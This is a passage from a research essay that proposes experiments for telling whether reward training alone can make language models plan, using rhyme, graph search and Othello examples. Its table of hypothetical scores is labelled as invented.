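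Researchers might find such evidence inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose reasoning scores were close to zero early in reward training and clearly positive by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviours that reward training built from scratch, unlike other features that it only amplified. That may be right, but a score near zero could also mean that the base model had the behaviour and seldom used it. Researchers could check by activating these features in the base model. If the behaviour appeared straight away, the base model probably already had the machinery for it.

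Theory also gives a reason to expect reward training to add planning that the text failed to teach. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that learn to find paths through graphs. It shows that a model trained on example paths may learn only which points tend to occur together, while reward training can lead to correct planning, mainly because the model explores. The paper reports similar behaviour in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. As in the star graph, learning from the examples hadn't required planning, so reward training added an ability the examples hadn't taught. The Sokoban agent is still a clearer case of reward training creating planning, because it had no examples to learn from.

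## Designing experiments that remove the confound

To show that rewarding outcomes can by itself make a language model plan, researchers need a model that was trained with outcome rewards and never on planned text. No widely used language model meets both conditions, so researchers have to train one. The designs below are ordered from the weakest, which keeps almost all the planned text, to the strongest, which uses no text at all.

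### Comparing a model before and after reward training

Users noticed that the first chat models rhymed far more reliably than their base models, and some wondered whether the extra training had taught them to plan their rhymes. Researchers could test this by running the same interventions on a base model and on a copy further trained only with rewards. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, so the design controls for both. If reward training taught the copy to plan, a rhyme representation should shape the earlier words of a line in the copy but not in the base model.

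A higher rhyme rate after reward training wouldn't show that the model had become better at planning. A base model may break off a poem to comment on it or start another, because web pages do the same. Reward training can suppress those habits, and the model will then finish more rhymes without planning any better. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a similar effect on counting problems. Qwen3-4B-Base got 42.5% of its sampled answers right before training and 60.3% after training with a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy when it always chose the most probable word fell slightly. A rhyme study therefore needs a second copy of the model, as a control, that is rewarded for finishing the couplet whether or not it rhymes.

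Researchers could measure backward planning with the test from Maar and colleagues, in which a model is given only the middle of a line and has to supply the ending. A single third model should complete the lines from both copies, since reward training might also change how well a model predicts endings.

Even a clear difference would not remove the confound, because reward training might only have activated a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

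### Removing some of the planned text

A base model trained only on text written before reasoning models existed can't have learned to plan from their traces. A cutoff before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would also exclude nearly all chatbot answers. Existing models with early cutoffs differ from newer ones in size and design, so researchers would do better to train two new models of the same size and design on equal amounts of text, one with the cutoff and one without. If both planned equally well, that would show that planning doesn't require machine-written text. But people planned much of the older text, so this design can only separate the influence of human-written text from that of machine-written text.

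Removing verse is a stronger control because it takes away direct examples of the skill under test. Researchers could strip poems, lyrics and jingles from an open training dataset such as OLMo 3's. The model could then learn which words rhyme from a pronouncing dictionary, without seeing any lines that lead up to a rhyme. If it learned from reward to choose earlier words to suit the rhyme, it would have done so without examples from poets.

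No filter would catch all the verse. If verse makes up 0.1% of a trillion words and a filter removes 99% of it, ten million words would remain, or more than half a million couplets at 15 words each. A more serious problem is that the model would still read other planned text, such as detective stories and computer programs. It could learn a general habit of planning from them and apply it to rhyme. This would be less likely if models learn to plan task by task, as Hanna and Ameisen conjecture. A failure to plan would also be hard to interpret, because the model might simply be bad at rhyming.

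### A proposed two-by-two experiment

Researchers could generate their own text instead of finding and deleting planned text. The following experiment is a proposal, and its scores are invented.

Researchers would create a small language, specify which of its words rhyme and which make sense together, and write a program that uses this information to generate two collections of couplets. For the planned collection, the program would pick an ending for the second line that rhymes with the first, then choose earlier words that lead up to it. For the improvised collection, it would write the second line up to the last word without using the sound of the first line, then pick a last word that rhymes, even if the result is nonsense.

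First lines would come in pairs with the same meaning but different sounds, like "grab it" and "seize it". The middle of the second line would be the same on average for both members of a pair in the improvised collection, but would differ in the planned collection.

Some networks would start from random weights and train only to predict the text in one of the collections. Others would have the same pretraining and then train by writing their own second lines, scoring 1 point for an ending that rhymes and makes sense and 0 for anything else. A program would award the points, because a language model might give higher scores to lines that resemble the planned poetry in its training data. The prediction-only networks would train further on their own collection so that both groups receive the same total number of updates.

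Researchers would give all the networks the same test of backward planning. They would look for a representation of the second line's end word that is present before the line begins, replace it with the representation of another end word, and check whether the rest of the line leads up to the new ending. The score would be the percentage of lines that do, minus the percentage that do after a random change of the same size. A network with no such representation would score 0.

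| Hypothesis | Planned text, prediction only | Planned text, then reward | Improvised text, prediction only | Improvised text, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning comes only from planned text, and reward has no effect on it | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward strengthens planning but can't create it | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome pressure can create planning | 40 | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Something is wrong with the improvised text | 40 | 60 | 25 | 50 |

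The networks trained on improvised text and then reward provide the decisive test. If outcome pressure can create planning, reward should raise their score from 0 to 45. If it can only strengthen existing planning, reward should add 20 points after training on planned text and nothing after training on improvised text. Today's language models resemble the networks trained on planned text, which should score at least 40 under every hypothesis, so finding planning in them does little to distinguish the hypotheses. The bottom row covers a possible flaw in the improvised text. A network trained only to predict that text shouldn't plan, so a score of 25 would suggest that the text's early words somehow depended on the rhyme.

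A score of 0 in the decisive cell would be harder to interpret than a score of 45, because the network might have failed to learn the task or learned to do it without planning. Reward can teach the network only if it sometimes succeeds by luck. If it writes a sensible rhyme in 10% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time, which is enough to learn from. But the network might learn to begin every line with something like "and then I saw a", which suits almost any noun and requires no planning. The invented language should therefore have no openings that suit most endings. Researchers should also report how much reward each network earned, because the score of a network that earned very little can't show what successful training would produce.

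Researchers could adopt Chaudhry's standard of evidence. Chaudhry recorded predictions before training any models, and counted a difference only if it was more than twice the usual variation between runs and had the same sign on a separate set of harder problems. One prediction was wrong, and the record made that easy to see.

### How filtering can spoil the improvised text

The improvised collection will contain many bad couplets. Keeping only those that happen to rhyme well and make sense would ruin the experiment.

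Suppose the improviser uses "like" in 30% of second lines, whatever the first line was. After "grab it", lines with "like" reach a good rhyme 60% of the time and other lines 20%. Among the couplets that survive the filter, the share with "like" is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56.

Suppose that after "seize it", lines with "like" succeed only 5% of the time, while other lines still succeed 20% of the time. The share of lines with "like" in the filtered text is then only 0.10. The improviser ignored the rhyme, but an early word now depends on it, as in planned text. Representing "rabbit" in advance therefore helps a network predict this text, just as it helps a network predict text from real planners.

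*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the general form of this result. Let *μ*(*τ*) be the probability that a writer produces the text *τ*, and *R*(*τ*) the reward for it, here 1 if the filter keeps the text and 0 if not. Training a network on the kept text then pulls it towards a distribution proportional to

*μ*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*).

A planner could produce exactly the same distribution of text as an improviser whose output is filtered, so the network's training text can't be used to determine which process produced it.

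Human verse is also often selected from drafts. A poet who improvises twenty lines and publishes the best one may produce much the same text as a poet who planned, so we can take the confound seriously without knowing how poets think.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model writes many answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Nobody else supplies examples, so this is a form of outcome pressure, but it may still be a poor substitute for ordinary reward training. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model answered 67.3% of test problems correctly and reward-trained models answered 77.8%. Models trained once on their kept answers to the same training problems scored 66.9%, and three rounds of sampling and filtering reached 70.1%. Ordinary reward training also uses the failed answers, and in this experiment it sampled new answers at each of its 300 steps.

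To keep the confound out of the improvised text, researchers should include every couplet, good or bad. They can then check that the words before the second line's ending are equally common after "grab it" and after "seize it".

Text can depend on its ending even if nobody discards any of it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. They describe drawing finished games uniformly from the tree of all possible games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead describes each move in this data as chosen uniformly from the valid moves.

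Picking each move at random gives a different distribution of games from picking whole games at random. Suppose one legal move leaves three possible ways to finish the game and the only other legal move leaves one. Someone who picks moves at random will play each half the time. Someone who picks one of the four finished games at random will get the first move 75% of the time, so early moves will depend on what can happen later even though no player looked ahead.

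### Networks that learned only by prediction

If the program that generated its training games picked each move at random, Othello-GPT belongs in the cell for improvised text and prediction-only training. It started from random weights and was trained only on lists of moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues could also read the state of the board from its activations, and changing that representation changed which moves it predicted. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the board in seven other language models trained on Othello.

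A network can therefore learn the state of a game from moves that nobody planned. But knowing the current board isn't planning, and these tests weren't designed to detect planning. Researchers could check whether Othello-GPT represents later moves in a way that affects its choice of earlier ones. If the training games really consist of random moves, researchers should find no such representations.

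Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, in which expert players planned their moves. Comparing the two versions would test whether learning to predict the moves of players who plan leads a network to look ahead. Both versions would need the same amount of training data, since there were only about 140,000 championship games, and the network trained on them predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

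Two studies with better evidence of planning belong in the cell where the training text is planned and the model is trained only to predict it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers from random weights to predict the next point on a path through a graph, given a shuffled list of the graph's links, a starting point and a goal. The targets count as planned because a program chose each next step to lead to the goal.

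A six-layer network learned the task almost perfectly, but only when trained on carefully chosen graphs. Ordinary random graphs usually required looking only one or two steps ahead. A network trained on them did badly when it had to look further, even at distances that had sometimes appeared in training. The planned couplets in the proposed experiment should therefore include many whose early words depend on the rhyme. Otherwise a low score might mean only that training rarely required planning.

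Saparov and colleagues found that the successful network worked on every point in the graph at once. The activations for each point encoded the set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. Each merge can double the distance searched, so that distance can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, identified a different method in a network trained to find paths through trees with 16 points. The network had 1.2 million parameters and solved 99.7% of new trees. It started at the goal and climbed one step towards the root with each layer after the first, covering up to five steps. For longer paths, it also worked backwards from other points in parallel and joined the pieces. To test this account, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on another tree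 for which the account predicted the same result. The network performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five steps.

Neither method appeared in the training text. Saparov and colleagues supplied only the correct next point, and Brinkmann and colleagues supplied the only path to the goal, which is the same whatever search algorithm finds it. Gradient training can therefore produce a planning method from the results of planning alone, which makes it more plausible that language models learned to plan couplets this way. But the networks were given the right answer to every training problem, so these experiments don't show what would happen if networks were trained only on a score.

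Training runs can fail, so each cell of the proposed experiment would need many runs from different starting weights. As Saparov and colleagues made the graphs larger, fewer of their 14 runs learned the training problems, and using larger networks didn't reliably fix this.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues came closest to varying text and reward independently when they fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions or both. But the models were already pretrained, and all the fine-tuning examples were worked solutions. All of their text therefore belongs on the planned side of the table, and the decisive cell is still empty.

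### Reward without any text

The strongest design trains a network from random weights on reward alone, in a task where it writes a sequence of symbols. Because the network never trains on text, it has no planners to imitate. If interventions then showed that the network planned, the planning would have come from training on reward.

The main risk is that the network never earns a reward and so learns nothing. Suppose it has to write a six-word line from a vocabulary of 500 words, and ten million of the possible lines rhyme and make sense. A random line has less than one chance in a billion of earning a reward. At those odds, the approximately 5.3 million outputs used in R1-Zero's training would probably not include a single success.

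*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem arises in a simpler task. The network receives the links of two separate chains, each with *n* points, and has to output the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can write intermediate points first, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

Suppose a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed small number of steps of the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the network learns to follow the chain, with a chance of at most *ε* of going wrong at each step, in a time proportional to at most

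*n*² / (*cε*²).

If every problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes until the training time reaches about *ε*² *e*^(*κn*), where *κ* is a positive constant, which effectively never happens for long chains. The proofs assume a very simple transformer with a slight initial preference for moving forwards, but Ran-Milo and colleagues report the same pattern in networks that started from small random weights.

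Including easy problems in reward training also helped a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solve systems of equations. The model solved 52.9% of the hardest problems when trained only on those, 96.2% when trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and 91.6% when trained on a mixture that left out the hardest ones.

The chain task shows that a transformer can learn multi-step reasoning from reward, but it doesn't test planning. The network moves from each point to the next, and nothing about the end of the chain affects its choice. The equation task comes closer to doing so. When the equations formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions worked backwards from the target variable and then calculated forwards, but Qwen had already learned from worked solutions.

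In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with every trainable weight at zero. Their transformer explored a hidden tree with *k* branches at each fork and earned a reward only when it reached a goal at the end of one branch. After training on trees one level deep, its chance of success on a tree with *l* levels was still at most proportional to 1/*k*^(*l*−1). Further training on trees with two levels taught it to search much deeper ones. One attention head tracked the branches it had tried, and another detected dead ends and sent it back.

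The result is an unusually clean case of search learned from reward, but the rules of the task helped the network a lot. An attempt fails if the network repeats a move from the same point, so the network can never return to a part of the tree it left unexplored. Depth-first search is therefore the only way to be sure of finding the goal. The search also takes place in the tree, not in the network's activations. The network keeps track of where it has been, but doesn't represent a later outcome and choose its steps to reach it. By the definition used here, Yang and colleagues have shown that a transformer can learn to explore systematically from reward, but not that it can learn to plan.

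The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied is still the best example of planning learned from reward alone, but it plays on a grid and doesn't write sequences. Repeating Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment with a different training signal could combine the two lines of work. The network and the trees would stay the same, but the network would never be shown a correct path. It would write its own path and receive a reward if that path reached the goal.

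Training would have to start with very short paths, because a network that names points at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a one-step path right but only a 1 in 4,096 chance with three steps. If the rewarded network also learned to work backwards from the goal, outcome pressure would have produced planning in a transformer that writes sequences. Researchers could then compare its mechanism with the one that the original network learned from correct paths. If the rewarded network did not learn to plan, they would have to check whether it had ever received enough reward to learn from. Even if it did, the same might not happen with the much larger vocabulary and looser rules of a human language.

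### Proofs that no writer had found

Some people may think these experiments are unnecessary because AI systems now do things no human has done. They might argue that if a model can solve a problem that nobody whose work it learned from could solve, it can't have learned to plan from them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test of this argument. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it while working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

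Nobody had written down a proof before, so Claude can't have copied one. This shows that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training text. But Claude may still have learned the habit of planning from text written by people who planned. A model can learn from published proofs to try a simpler case first, or to look for an intermediate result that would imply the theorem, and then use these habits on a problem nobody has solved. Human mathematicians also prove new theorems with methods their teachers taught them.

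Alpöge also did some of the planning. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in a simpler mathematical setting and steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with an important suggestion near the end. The finished Lean code doesn't show how much each of them planned.

The proof counts against the idea that a model which learned to plan from text cannot plan better than its teachers. It is weaker evidence about outcome pressure, because a model could have found the proof whether reward training created its planning or only improved what it had learned from text.

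In games, too, a system's strength is weak evidence of where its planning came from. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human, but its programmers supplied its search. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward, even though the puzzles it solves are ones people can also solve.
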